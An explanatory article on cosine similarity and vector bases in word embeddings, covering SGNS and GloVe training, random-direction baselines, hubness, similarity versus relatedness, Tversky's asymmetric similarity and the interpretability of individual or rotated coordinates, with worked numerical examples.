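# Cosine similarity and vector bases in word embeddings: what the geometry shows and when it misleads

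## What is a word embedding, and what does cosine similarity measure?

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, which a computer learns from how people use the word in text. The list typically has between 50 and 1,000 numbers. These are the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions, and they also describe a vector, an arrow from the origin to that point. Words with related meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is the standard measure of how similar two vectors' directions are. It is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

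Programmers use cosine similarity to find the words closest to a given word, and linguists use it to track changes in a word's meaning. Researchers also interpret single coordinates as shades of meaning and directions as relations between words. Whether these interpretations are sound depends on how training produced the vectors and on what cosine similarity leaves out.

### Meaning from neighbouring words

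The idea comes from linguists of the 1950s, among them Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, who noticed that synonyms turn up in the same surroundings: *oculist* and *eye-doctor* both occur near *eye* and *examined*. Linguists call the general claim, that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, the distributional hypothesis. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with *ongchoi*, a word English borrowed from Cantonese. A reader who meets ongchoi sautéed with garlic and served over rice, and who has met spinach and chard in the same company, will take it for a leafy green. (It is a relative of the morning glory, sometimes called water spinach.)

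A program can draw the same inference by counting how often each word appears within a few words of *ongchoi*, then doing the same for every other word. The counts form a table with one row per word and one column per neighbour, and each row is a vector. These vectors ignore word order and grammar but still capture much of the words' meaning. *From Frequency to Meaning* (Turney and Pantel, 2010) cites a 2003 system, built on such counts, that answered 92.5% of the multiple-choice synonym questions from the TOEFL, a test of English for university applicants, compared with an average human score of 64.5%.

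The programmer chooses how many words on either side count as a word's neighbourhood, and the choice changes the result. In an experiment that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the words closest to *Hogwarts* were other fictional schools, such as *Sunnydale*, when the neighbourhood was two words on either side, and *Dumbledore* and *Malfoy* when it was five.

### Dot product, norm and cosine

Suppose a small text gives these counts for three words against three neighbours:

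| | fur | pet | engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| kitten | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 1 | 7 |

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results:

x · y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ

For *cat* and *kitten* it is 8×4 + 6×3 + 0×0 = 50, and for *cat* and *car* it is 6. The norm of a vector is its length, which follows from Pythagoras: ‖x‖ = √(x · x). *Cat* has norm 10, *kitten* 5 and *car* √50, about 7.07. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both norms:

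cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The cosine similarity of *cat* and *kitten* is 50 / (10 × 5) = 1, the maximum, even though one vector is twice as long as the other. For *cat* and *car* it is 6 / (10 × 7.07), or about 0.08, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 85 degrees. Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their dot product is zero. For count vectors, this happens when the two words share no neighbours. Counts are never negative, so the cosine of two count vectors cannot fall below zero. Learned embeddings can have negative entries, so their cosines can take any value from −1 to 1.

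The division matters because the raw dot product tends to be larger for common words. In the table, *cat* has a dot product of 6 with *car* and only 3 with *kitten*, though the rows for *cat* and *kitten* differ only in how often the words occur. Turney and Pantel point out that a frequent word has a long count vector and a rare word a short one, even though the two may be synonyms. The cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths. Using real counts from Wikipedia of how often each word occurs near *pie*, *data* and *computer*, Jurafsky and Martin get a cosine of 0.996 between *digital* and *information* and 0.018 between *cherry* and *information*.

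Dividing by the norm also discards any information in the norm. *Semantics at an Angle* (You, 2025) argues that in learned embeddings this can include how informative a word is.

### Cosine and distance

The other obvious way to compare two points is the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance between them, ‖x − y‖. On raw counts, it can disagree badly with cosine similarity. For example, a rare word, *piston*, with counts (0, 1, 2) is 4.90 from *kitten*, which makes it closer than *cat*, at a distance of 5. But the cosine similarity between *kitten* and *piston* is 0.27, compared with 1 between *kitten* and *cat*.

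The disagreement vanishes once every vector has length one. Dividing a vector by its norm gives a unit vector with the same direction, so that *cat* and *kitten* both become (0.8, 0.6, 0). For unit vectors u and v,

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 u · v = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

and therefore

cos(u, v) = 1 − ½ ‖u − v‖²

If the vectors have unit length, a higher cosine always means a shorter distance, so sorting a vocabulary by closeness to *cat* gives the same list with either measure.

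Many programs compute a "cosine distance" by subtracting the cosine from 1. The name is misleading because a mathematical distance must satisfy the triangle inequality: the distance from A to C is never greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Cosine distance violates this for three unit vectors in a plane at 0, 45 and 90 degrees.

| Measure | 0° to 45° | 45° to 90° | Sum of the two steps | 0° to 90° directly |
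|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − cosine | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.586 | 1 |
| Angle | 45° | 45° | 90° | 90° |
| Euclidean distance | 0.765 | 0.765 | 1.531 | 1.414 |

The detour is much shorter than the direct way by cosine distance. This happens because 1 − cosine is half a *squared* distance, as the formula above shows, and squaring enlarges long distances more than short ones. The angle itself (the arccosine of the similarity) and the Euclidean distance between unit vectors both obey the triangle inequality. All three measures rank words in the same order, but search methods that use the triangle inequality to skip candidates can miss a true neighbour if they use cosine distance.

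### From documents to words

Cosine similarity entered the study of text through document search. According to *The Most Influential Paper Gerard Salton Never Wrote* (Dubin, 2004), Salton, the computer scientist behind the SMART retrieval system, recommended it as early as 1963. In such a system, each document and each query is a vector with one entry per term. If a long report and a short note on the same subject use terms in the same proportions, their vectors may be far apart because the report uses every term more often, but the angle between them is small. *A Vector Space Model for Automatic Indexing* (Salton, Wong and Yang, 1975) therefore scaled all document vectors to length one and pictured documents as points on a sphere.

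Stanford NLP's *Dot products*, a section of a 2008 textbook on retrieval, compares three novels using counts of just three words, *affection*, *jealous* and *gossip*. Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility* has a cosine of 0.999 with her *Pride and Prejudice* and 0.888 with Emily Brontë's *Wuthering Heights*. Even in retrieval, though, a document's length can bear on its relevance. Stanford NLP also describes a later correction for this, pivoted normalisation, which leaves document vectors with lengths other than one.

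Word vectors came from the same table of terms and documents. In 1990, Scott Deerwester and colleagues observed that its rows describe words just as its columns describe documents, and that the rows can be compared in the same way. Researchers kept using the cosine, now to remove the effect of word frequency rather than document length. Turney and Pantel report that the cosine performed best overall in a 2007 comparison of six measures on four word-similarity tasks.

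Count vectors have a weakness that changing the similarity measure can't fix. Each neighbouring word has its own axis, perpendicular to all the others, so two words don't score as more similar when one occurs near *car* and the other near *automobile*. Dubin notes that readers took Salton's perpendicular axes as a claim that words occur independently of each other, when the axes only described how his program computed a score. Still, the program did treat *car* and *automobile* as unrelated. Vectors with far fewer axes than there are words force related neighbours to share axes. Deerwester's group obtained such vectors by compressing the table of counts, while the methods that made embeddings popular learn them instead.

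### How SGNS learns its vectors

The best-known method for learning word embeddings is skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), part of the word2vec software that Tomas Mikolov's team at Google published in 2013. It trains vectors to predict whether one word is likely to occur near another. SGNS stores two vectors for every word: a word vector w, used when the word is the centre word, and a context vector c, used when it appears as a neighbour of another word. It estimates the probability that one word is a real neighbour of another as σ(c · w), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A dot product of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and 4 gives about 0.98.

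Training starts from random vectors and runs through the text. At the word *apricot* in "tablespoon of apricot jam", the program takes a real neighbour, *jam*, with context vector c, and draws k random words, perhaps *Tolstoy* and *matrix*, with context vectors n₁ to nₖ. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

L = −log σ(c · w) − Σᵢ log σ(−nᵢ · w)

It falls when w has a large dot product with the context vector of *jam* and strongly negative ones with those of *Tolstoy* and *matrix*. After each example the program adjusts all the vectors involved by a small step. For the word vector the step is

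w ← w + η [ (1 − σ(c · w)) c − Σᵢ σ(nᵢ · w) nᵢ ]

where η is a small constant. The vector of *apricot* thus moves towards the context vector of *jam* and away from the random ones, and it moves further the worse the current estimate is.

Without the random words, the task would have a useless solution. Goldberg and Levy (2014) show in *word2vec Explained* that if all vectors were identical, with dot products of about 40, the program would give every pair a probability near 1 of being real. They also suggest a reason for storing two vectors per word. Words seldom occur next to themselves, so *dog* as a neighbour of *dog* should get a low score. With only one vector per word, that score would come from the dot product of a vector with itself, which cannot be negative.

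In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) recommend 5 to 20 random words per real neighbour for small collections of text and 2 to 5 for large ones. They draw each random word in proportion to its frequency raised to the power 3/4, which gives rare words a somewhat better chance of being drawn. They found this power by trial. They also drop most occurrences of very common words before training. With their usual setting, a word that makes up 1% of the text loses about 97% of its occurrences.

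The loss contains only dot products between word vectors and context vectors, but the cosine of *cat* and *kitten* compares two word vectors. The usual justification is that the two words have many of the same neighbours, so training pulls both word vectors towards the same context vectors. Goldberg and Levy called this reasoning "very hand-wavy", and wrote "We don't really know" in answer to why the method produces good representations. Later in 2014 they connected SGNS mathematically to a weighted table of counts, which made the method less mysterious.

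### How GloVe differs

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, start from the completed table. Their method first counts, over the whole text, how often each word j occurs near each word i, a number Xᵢⱼ in which a neighbour d words away adds only 1/d. The motivation lies in ratios of probabilities. In a text of 6 billion words, *solid* is 8.9 times as likely to occur near *ice* as near *steam*, and *gas* only 0.085 times as likely. For *water*, which goes with both, the ratio is 1.36, and for *fashion*, which goes with neither, 0.96. The ratio picks out the neighbours that tell ice from steam. Since the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, vectors whose dot products match logarithms of counts can express such ratios through their differences. GloVe therefore minimises

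J = Σᵢⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ · cⱼ + bᵢ + dⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is a word vector and cⱼ a context vector, as in SGNS, while bᵢ and dⱼ are single numbers that account for how common each word is. The weight f rises with the count and levels off at 1 once the count reaches 100, so rare pairs, whose counts are less reliable, matter less. Pairs that never occur together have weight zero, so they add nothing to the sum. After training, Pennington and colleagues add each word's two vectors to get its embedding, whereas users of SGNS often keep only the word vector.

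SGNS learns to distinguish real word pairs from random ones as it goes through the text, while GloVe fits a table of co-occurrence counts by least squares. Both learn from which words occur together, and neither includes the cosine in its loss. The two teams used the cosine after training, to find the nearest words and to test their vectors. For their similarity tests, Pennington and colleagues rescaled each coordinate across the vocabulary before taking the cosine.

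### One vector per word, or one per occurrence

SGNS and GloVe produce static embeddings, in which each word has one vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. The vector for *mouse* therefore combines the rodent and the computer device. Language models such as BERT compute contextual embeddings, in which each occurrence of a word gets a vector that depends on the surrounding sentence, so *mouse* has different vectors in a sentence about cheese and one about screens.

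The cosine between two static embeddings compares two vocabulary entries, each a blend of all the word's uses in the training text. With contextual embeddings, it compares two particular occurrences, which may be of the same word. To get a single cosine for *cat* and *car* from contextual embeddings, someone must first decide which occurrences to use or how to average them.

### Axes, rotations and principal components

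A basis is a set of axes that gives every vector in the space exactly one list of coordinates. The axes in the table of counts are *fur*, *pet* and *engine*, but the same three vectors can have different coordinates in another basis. One such basis consists of the unit vectors (0.8, 0.6, 0), (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are also at right angles to each other. In this basis, *cat* becomes (10, 0, 0), *kitten* (5, 0, 0) and *car* (0.6, 0.8, 7). The dot product of *cat* and *car* is still 6, and their cosine is still 0.08.

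This change of coordinates is a rotation. Rotations and mirror reflections are represented by matrices Q with QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. They preserve dot products, so (Qx) · (Qy) = x · y for any two vectors, and therefore preserve all lengths and angles. However, the first coordinate no longer counts occurrences near *fur*, because it now mixes *fur* and *pet*. Learned embeddings have no labelled axes even before a rotation, so it is doubtful that any one coordinate means anything.

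Stretching an axis, however, can change the cosine. If the counts for *pet* were multiplied by ten in every row, the cosine of *cat* and *car* would rise from 0.08 to 0.81. An inner product is a rule that assigns lengths and angles to vectors. The ordinary dot product is one such rule, and stretching an axis before taking the dot product is equivalent to choosing a different one. Search engines stretch axes on purpose. When Salton and colleagues gave more weight to terms that few documents contain, retrieval improved by about 14%.

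Covariance describes how a whole set of vectors spreads out. For coordinates i and j it is the average, over all the vectors, of

(xᵢ − mᵢ)(xⱼ − mⱼ)

where mᵢ and mⱼ are the averages of the two coordinates. It is positive when the coordinates tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low; for a coordinate with itself it is the variance. Across *cat*, *kitten* and *car*, the covariance of *fur* and *pet* is 6.7 and that of *fur* and *engine* −9.3.

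Principal components are a basis computed from the covariances. The first component is the direction along which the vectors vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. For the three words, the first component is roughly (0.66, 0.40, −0.64), with *fur* and *pet* at one end and *engine* at the other, and it accounts for 93% of the variance. Two-dimensional plots of embeddings often show only the first two components. Mikolov and colleagues plotted countries and their capitals this way from 1,000-dimensional vectors. Two words that are very close in such a plot may be far apart in the directions it omits.

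## What does a given cosine value say about two words?

A cosine of 0.3 has no fixed meaning. Two random directions have about a one in 60 chance of a cosine at least that high in 50 dimensions, and less than a one in ten million chance in 300 dimensions. Even when a cosine is far above chance, the words may be synonyms, opposites or just part of the same topic.

### The cosine of two random directions

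Let u be a unit vector in n dimensions that is equally likely to point in any direction, and let v be a fixed unit vector. Rotating the space leaves every cosine unchanged, so we can assume v lies along the first axis. The cosine is then u₁, the first coordinate of u. Since u and −u are equally likely, u₁ averages zero. The squares of the n coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so each averages 1/n. The cosine of two random directions therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. In high dimensions its distribution is close to normal.

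| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Typical highest cosine among 50,000 random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.141 | 0.55 |
| 300 | 0.058 | 0.24 |
| 768 | 0.036 | 0.15 |
| 3,072 | 0.018 | 0.08 |

The last column matters for nearest-neighbour lists because a search through a vocabulary picks out the largest of many cosines. The largest of 50,000 typically lies a little over four standard deviations above the mean, so in 300 dimensions even a random vector would have a nearest neighbour with a cosine of about 0.24.

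The formula gives a first reference point, but real embeddings aren't random, and in some models even unrelated words have cosines far above zero. The range of cosines between randomly chosen words in the same model is a better baseline.

About 17% of random pairs of directions in three dimensions are within 10 degrees of a right angle, compared with 99.7% in 300 dimensions. At most 300 directions can all be exactly perpendicular to one another in 300 dimensions, but vastly more can be nearly perpendicular. Among 50,000 random directions, the closest pair would be about 70 degrees apart. An embedding space can therefore keep many more words apart than it has axes.

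In SGNS, if a word's vector had a cosine of −1 with the vector for *cat*, its dot product with every context vector would have the opposite sign to *cat*'s. Such a vector would suit a word that tends to occur near exactly the words that *cat* tends not to occur near. A right angle, which gives a cosine of 0, doesn't make two words opposites in this way.

Two vectors can be at right angles and still be statistically dependent. The lists (−1, 0, 1) and (1, −2, 1) have a dot product of zero, yet the rule y = 3x² − 2 gives every value in the second from the matching value in the first. Two words can also have nearly perpendicular vectors and still occur together very often. If a program counts only adjacent words, the main neighbour of *Puerto* is *Rico*, while that of *Rico* is *Puerto*, so their count vectors have little in common.

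### Hubs

Some words, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. In *Improving zero-shot learning by mitigating the hubness problem*, Dinu, Lazaridou and Baroni (2014) used 300-dimensional word2vec vectors for 200,000 Italian words to list the 20 nearest neighbours of 1,500 test words by cosine. A word in the vocabulary appeared in an average of 0.15 lists, but the biggest hub appeared in 11.

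The problem grew when Dinu and her colleagues used the vectors for translation. They fitted a linear map from English vectors to Italian ones, then listed the Italian words closest to each mapped English word. The string *blockmonthoff* now appeared in 40 of the 1,500 lists and the date *04.02.05* in 26. The program translated *backwardness* as *11/09/2002*. They then reversed the search by ranking the English words by closeness to each Italian word and choosing the Italian word for which *backwardness* ranked highest. With a map fitted to 5,000 word pairs, this raised the share of correct translations from 30.3% to 37.7%.

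*Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) explains how hubs arise. In high dimensions, the distances between random points become nearly equal. In the paper's 300-dimensional example, most distances were around 25 and none was below 20. A point slightly closer to the centre of the data than the rest is also slightly closer to almost every other point, and because the distances are so similar, this is enough to put it on many nearest-neighbour lists.

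High dimension alone doesn't produce many hubs under cosine similarity, however. Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, measured how lopsided the distribution of list appearances was, with 0 meaning perfectly balanced. For normally distributed random points the score reached 11.62, but after they scaled every vector to length one it was at most 0.37. Random directions have no centre for a hub to be near. Embeddings do if they favour some directions over others, and in the translation experiment the words closest in direction to the average test vector did tend to appear in more lists. The tendency was modest, with a Spearman correlation of 0.30. (This measure compares two rankings and runs from −1 for reversed order to 1 for the same order.)

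Language models have hubs too. A model stores a vector for each token (a word, part of a word or other string) and uses it to score that token as a possible next token. Nielsen and colleagues compared these vectors with each other in five models. By Euclidean distance, the biggest hubs were mostly junk tokens, such as long runs of spaces and a marker used for padding. When they scaled the vectors to unit length, so that Euclidean distance ranks neighbours in the same order as cosine similarity, hubness remained high in four of the five models.

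Some hubs are harmless. When the models predict the next token, a few candidates also come up repeatedly, but these are common words such as *the* and *and*, which are often correct. On one collection of texts, the model Pythia's top prediction was right 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% of the time when it wasn't.

### Similar or only related

*Car* and *lorry* are similar because both are vehicles, while *car* and *road* are related but are different kinds of thing. Two standard sets of human ratings give very different scores for *car* and *road*.

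Raters for WordSim-353 (2001) gave 353 word pairs a "similarity score" from 0 to 10, but the instructions defined 0 as "totally unrelated" and 10 as "VERY closely related". Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) objected in *SimLex-999* that people following these instructions rate relatedness. For example, *coffee* and *cup* scored higher than *car* and *train*. For their own set of 999 pairs, they told raters to judge how close two words are to being synonyms. They gave *cup* and *mug* as an example of synonyms and *alligator* and *crocodile* as near-synonyms, and warned that *car* and *tyre*, or *car* and *motorway*, are related but not very similar.

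Word pairs that appear in both WordSim-353 and SimLex-999 show how the two sets differ. *Coast* and *shore* score about 9 in each, but *clothes* and *closet* score 8.00 in WordSim-353 and 1.96 in SimLex-999 (Torabi Asr, Zinkov and Jones, 2018, *Querying Word Embeddings for Similarity and Relatedness*).

To test embeddings against such ratings, researchers rank the pairs by cosine and compute the Spearman correlation with the human ranking. Hill and colleagues obtained correlations between 0.098 and 0.414 on SimLex-999, with word2vec the highest. Every model they tested did better on WordSim-353, where an earlier team had reported 0.713. Rater disagreement doesn't explain the gap, because the average correlation between two raters was 0.67 on SimLex and 0.61 on WordSim. All the neural models also did worse on the 333 SimLex pairs that people associate most strongly, which suggests that relatedness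 was distorting their similarity scores.

The cosine between static embeddings is thus a better guide to relatedness than to similarity. But relatedness and similarity overlap. Among pairs of words that people associate with each other, Hill and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between the strength of the association and the words' closeness in WordNet, a database that arranges words by category.

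Antonyms are the clearest example of words that can have a high cosine without having similar meanings. *Hot* and *cold* both occur near *water*, *weather* and *very*, so training pulls their vectors towards many of the same context vectors. WordSim-353 didn't reveal this problem because its instructions were to rate antonyms as similar. SimLex raters, by contrast, gave *smart* and *dumb* a similarity score of 0.60 out of 10, and *shrink* and *grow* 0.23. A program that looks for synonyms by cosine alone can't reliably exclude such pairs.

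The size of the context window used in training also affects which relation the cosine reflects. A wide window takes in words from the whole topic, so *car* comes closer to *road* and *driver*. A narrow window records mostly the words that fit directly around *car*. These also fit around *lorry*, so *car* and *lorry* come closer together. Window size can visibly change a list of neighbours, as in the *Hogwarts* example, but it has only a small effect on overall scores. When Torabi Asr and colleagues widened the window of a 300-dimensional SGNS model from 3 words to 10, the correlation with SimLex-999 fell from 0.44 to 0.41, while the correlation with a set of pure relatedness scores rose from 0.19 to 0.23.

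Hill and colleagues found that window size mattered even less. Narrowing word2vec's window from 10 words to 2 made a negligible difference overall, though it helped with adjectives and verbs. A model based on compressed counts did slightly better with the wider window. They saw a clearer gain from vectors trained on grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its object, instead of on whatever words were nearby. This gain was comparatively large on strongly associated pairs, where similarity is hardest to tell from relatedness.

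### Similarity in one direction

The cosine of *leopard* and *tiger* is the same in either order, but people's similarity judgements can depend on the order. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky gave 69 students 21 pairs of countries and asked which order they preferred in a phrase comparing the two. Sixty-six chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and three chose the reverse. Two further groups of 77 rated the similarity of each pair on a 20-point scale, with the order of the countries swapped between groups. Ratings were significantly higher on average when the more prominent country came second.

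To explain this, Tversky proposed that people compare lists of features. If object a has the features A and object b the features B, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

The function f measures how prominent a set of features is. The first term covers the features that a and b share, the second those that only a has and the third those that only b has. Tversky argued that people asked how similar a is to b concentrate on a, so its distinctive features count for more and α is greater than β. If the prominence of separate features simply adds up, swapping the objects changes the score by

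S(a, b) − S(b, a) = (α − β)(f(B) − f(A))

The score is higher when the more prominent of the two comes second. For example, people know more about China than about North Korea, so China's distinctive features reduce the score more when China comes first.

Tversky also questioned whether human similarity follows the triangle inequality. Jamaica is similar to Cuba in location, and Cuba was similar to Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Angles between vectors do follow the triangle inequality, which limits how dissimilar Jamaica and Russia can be if both are close to Cuba. If each has a cosine of 0.9 with Cuba, their cosine with each other must be at least 0.62. If each has a cosine of 0.7 with Cuba, it can be about zero.

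These results don't rule out symmetric measures for every purpose. Tversky accepted that symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others.

Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation*, tested word2vec and GloVe against a large record of free associations, in which 6,000 people had given the first word that came to mind for each cue. An earlier analysis had found that for more than 85% of the pairs, one direction was at least ten times as likely as the other. The cosine can't reproduce any of this, so Nematzadeh and colleagues also turned the vectors into conditional probabilities:

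p(b | a) = exp(a · b) / Z(a), where Z(a) = Σ exp(a · w) over all words w

The dot product is the same in both directions, but the denominator isn't. Dividing one probability by the other gives

p(b | a) / p(a | b) = Z(b) / Z(a)

The asymmetry comes entirely from one number per word, which is large when the word's vector is long or points the same way as many others. In Tversky's formula, the asymmetry also comes from one number per object, its prominence.

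Nematzadeh and colleagues compared these ratios with the human ones for 7,096 pairs. The correlation was at most 0.20 for word2vec, but 0.48 for GloVe vectors trained on about 6 billion words. A topic model, which describes words by their probability in various topics and has no geometry of this kind, reached 0.49 after training on only 8 million words.

The conditional probabilities did not fix the problem with the triangle inequality. People strongly link *asteroid* to *belt* and *belt* to *buckle* without linking *asteroid* to *buckle*. The human data contained many such triples, but in word2vec and GloVe, the third link was never weak when the first two were very strong. Static embeddings are at a disadvantage here because they use one vector for both meanings of *belt*.

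Free association isn't quite the same as judged similarity, though. As Tversky noted, people may think of *tiger* after *leopard* more often than the reverse partly because *tiger* is the more common word. The test therefore shows that the cosine misses a strong asymmetry in free association, which may be larger than the asymmetry in judged similarity.

### Asymmetric scores from the same vectors

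SGNS learns a word vector and a context vector for each word, so the cosine between one word's word vector and the other's context vector is another score that depends on which word comes first. Torabi Asr and colleagues tested this score against data from people who saw the names of 100 objects and listed related words, leaving out merely similar ones. With a 10-word window, the cosine between the cue's word vector and the response's context vector had a correlation of 0.26 with how often people gave that response. The correlation was 0.20 with the roles swapped and 0.23 for the ordinary cosine of two word vectors. On SimLex-999, the ordinary cosine did better, at 0.41 against 0.37.

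The gain is small, but it is in the direction we would expect from the training method, because the mixed score reflects whether two words occur together, while the ordinary cosine reflects whether they have the same neighbours. In GloVe, the mixed score again did better on relatedness, but swapping the roles made no clear difference.

Contextual embeddings allow similarity to be measured from a classifier's mistakes. In *Rethinking Word Similarity*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify a word from its BERT vector. If it often mistakes vectors of *cat* for *animal*, then *cat* counts as similar to *animal*. It mistook *animal* for *cat* less often, as Tversky's theory predicts. The classifier's scores also correlated better with human ratings than the cosine of averaged BERT vectors did (0.67 against 0.54 on WordSim-353, and 0.44 against 0.39 on SimLex-999). Symmetry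 is therefore a limitation of the cosine, since asymmetric scores can be computed from the same vectors.

### Newer embedding models

Recent embedding models match human ratings much better than static embeddings do. Most of them turn a sentence or passage into one vector, but they also accept a single word. Ranjan (2025) tested seven in *One Word Is Not Enough*. The best, from Cohere, reached a correlation of 0.600 with the SimLex-999 ratings when given bare words, and 0.692 when the phrase "Represent the semantic concept:" came before each word. Among the static embeddings in Ranjan's comparison that used only text, the best reached 0.48.

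The second figure is slightly above the 0.67 correlation between two human raters, but that comparison favours the model because its score measures agreement with the average of at least 36 people, which is more stable than any one person's ratings. WordSim-353 allows a fairer comparison, because Hill and colleagues calculated that one rater's agreement with the average of the others was 0.756. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large reached 0.811 with the same phrase in front, so it predicted the average rating better than a typical rater did. Ranjan chose the best of several phrasings on the same word pairs used for the test, which may have slightly inflated the results.

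The cosines from these models depend heavily on how the user enters the word. Voyage AI's voyage-3 had a correlation of −0.07 with the SimLex ratings when given bare words, no better than chance, and 0.587 when given the added phrase. Putting a single space before each word lowered text-embedding-3-large's correlation with WordSim-353 from 0.723 to 0.551. Cosines from such a model are therefore comparable only if the wording and spacing of the input are kept the same.

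The choice of measure also matters. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) compared two ways of scoring the same vectors, which came from a language model given 48 demonstrations. Cosine scores had a correlation of 0.705 with SimLex-999 and 0.668 with a set of relatedness ratings. The other method ranks each vector's coordinates by size and correlates the two words' rankings. Its scores had correlations of 0.771 and 0.755. Unlike the cosine, the ranking method depends on the basis, because rotating the axes changes which coordinates are large.

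## Do the individual coordinates of an embedding mean anything?

A single coordinate of an SGNS or GloVe vector generally has no meaning, because rotating the axes doesn't change the training loss. After training, researchers can rotate the axes so that many of them line up with recognisable topics, such as cars or ships. In transformers, the family of language models that includes BERT, training does give some coordinates a special status, but that doesn't necessarily make them meaningful.

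### Why the axes are arbitrary

The losses of SGNS and GloVe depend on the vectors only through dot products between word vectors and context vectors. Rotating all these vectors in the same way preserves the dot products, so neither loss changes. The cosines don't change either. Any trained embedding therefore has infinitely many rotated versions that fit the text equally well, and the loss doesn't single out any set of axes.

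Two vectors in a plane show what this does to the coordinates:

| | Original axes | After a 45-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|
| First vector | (3, 1) | (1.41, 2.83) |
| Second vector | (1, 3) | (−1.41, 2.83) |
| Dot product | 6 | 6 |
| Cosine | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Someone who read the first coordinate as a measure of size would conclude from the original axes that both words stand for large things, but from the rotated axes that one stands for a large thing and the other for a small one.

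The SGNS training steps don't favour any axes either. Each step adds multiples of context vectors to a word vector, and the multiples depend only on dot products. If training started from rotated vectors and used the same examples in the same order, it would produce the same embedding, rotated. The axes in a downloaded SGNS file therefore depend on the random starting vectors.

In a table of counts, each coordinate records how often a word occurs near one particular neighbour. Kenyon-Dean (2019), in *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form*, contrasts this with learned embeddings, noting that nobody can pinpoint what a single element of one stands for. Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, listed the five words with the highest values on randomly chosen coordinates of a 300-dimensional SGNS model.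 One list was *householder*, *asked*, *indicted*, *there* and *ethnic*. Another, *score*, *two*, *best*, *three* and *four*, had something to do with numbers, but they found only a few such coordinates.

### The word-intrusion test

People can easily see a theme in a list of words after the fact, so the word-intrusion test adds a word that doesn't belong and checks whether people can find it. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) took the four words with the highest values on a coordinate and added an intruder from the bottom half of the same ranking. To keep the intruder from standing out just because it was odd or rare, they chose a word in the top 10% on some other coordinate. In one example, the intruder was *identity*, shown with *naval*, *industrial*, *technological* and *marine*.

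Faruqui and colleagues tested only the 25 ordinary coordinates with the highest variance in each of four sets of embeddings. Their three judges found 57% of the intruders, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, tested both ends of all 512 axes of a word2vec model, and their judges found 31%.

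Both results are above chance, but this doesn't show that the coordinates are meaningful. The top four words on an axis are extreme cases from a large vocabulary, and words far out in the same direction are probably somewhat related, whichever direction it is. The original coordinates' score is therefore a better baseline than 20% for judging a new set of axes.

Because human judges are expensive, Park and colleagues used an automatic version. They divided the average cosine distance between the intruder and the top five words by the average cosine distance among those five. A ratio of 1 means that the intruder is no further from the others than they are from each other. The ratio relies on the embedding's own cosines to measure whether words belong together, so it can't replace a human judgement of whether they share a theme.

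### Principal components and sparse rotations

Principal components, which are directions ordered by variance, are the most familiar choice of new axes. The first few can be interpretable. Musil and Mareček report that the first component typically separates verbs from nouns, and that later ones split off smaller classes such as modal verbs. But a high-variance component may mix several topics, and the many low-variance ones are often noise. When Musil and Mareček had GPT-3.5 look for intruders, it found 27% of them on principal components and 28% on raw word2vec coordinates.

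Another approach looks for axes on which each word has a few large coordinates and many small ones. Park and colleagues borrowed it from psychology, where researchers use it to sort questionnaire items into underlying factors. Let λᵢⱼ be coordinate j of word i after a rotation. The program searches for the rotation that minimises

f = (1 − κ) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₗ≠ⱼ λᵢⱼ² λᵢₗ² + κ Σⱼ Σᵢ Σₖ≠ᵢ λᵢⱼ² λₖⱼ²

The first sum is large when a word has high values on several axes at once, and the second is large when many words have high values on the same axis. The number κ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two sums. With κ = 0, the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) together score 36, and after the 45-degree rotation they score 64. No rotation gives a score below 36, so minimizing the score would keep the original axes, even though the cosine is 0.6 whichever axes are used.

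On the SGNS vectors, the best rotation of this kind raised the distance ratio from 1.258 to 1.596. The top words on one randomly chosen axis were now *twitter*, *facebook*, *youtube*, *myspace* and *internet*, and on another *paintings*, *portraits*, *painting*, *drawings* and *painter*. Some axes were grammatical, with top words such as *that*, *which* and *when*. Rotation doesn't change cosine similarities, so the correlation with SimLex-999 stayed at 0.374 and the analogy scores stayed the same too.

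The two ends of a rotated axis are not always opposite in meaning. One axis had *depends*, *depend* and *rely* at one end and words that follow them in a sentence, *on*, *upon* and *onto*, at the other. On most axes, one end was clearly easier to interpret than the other.

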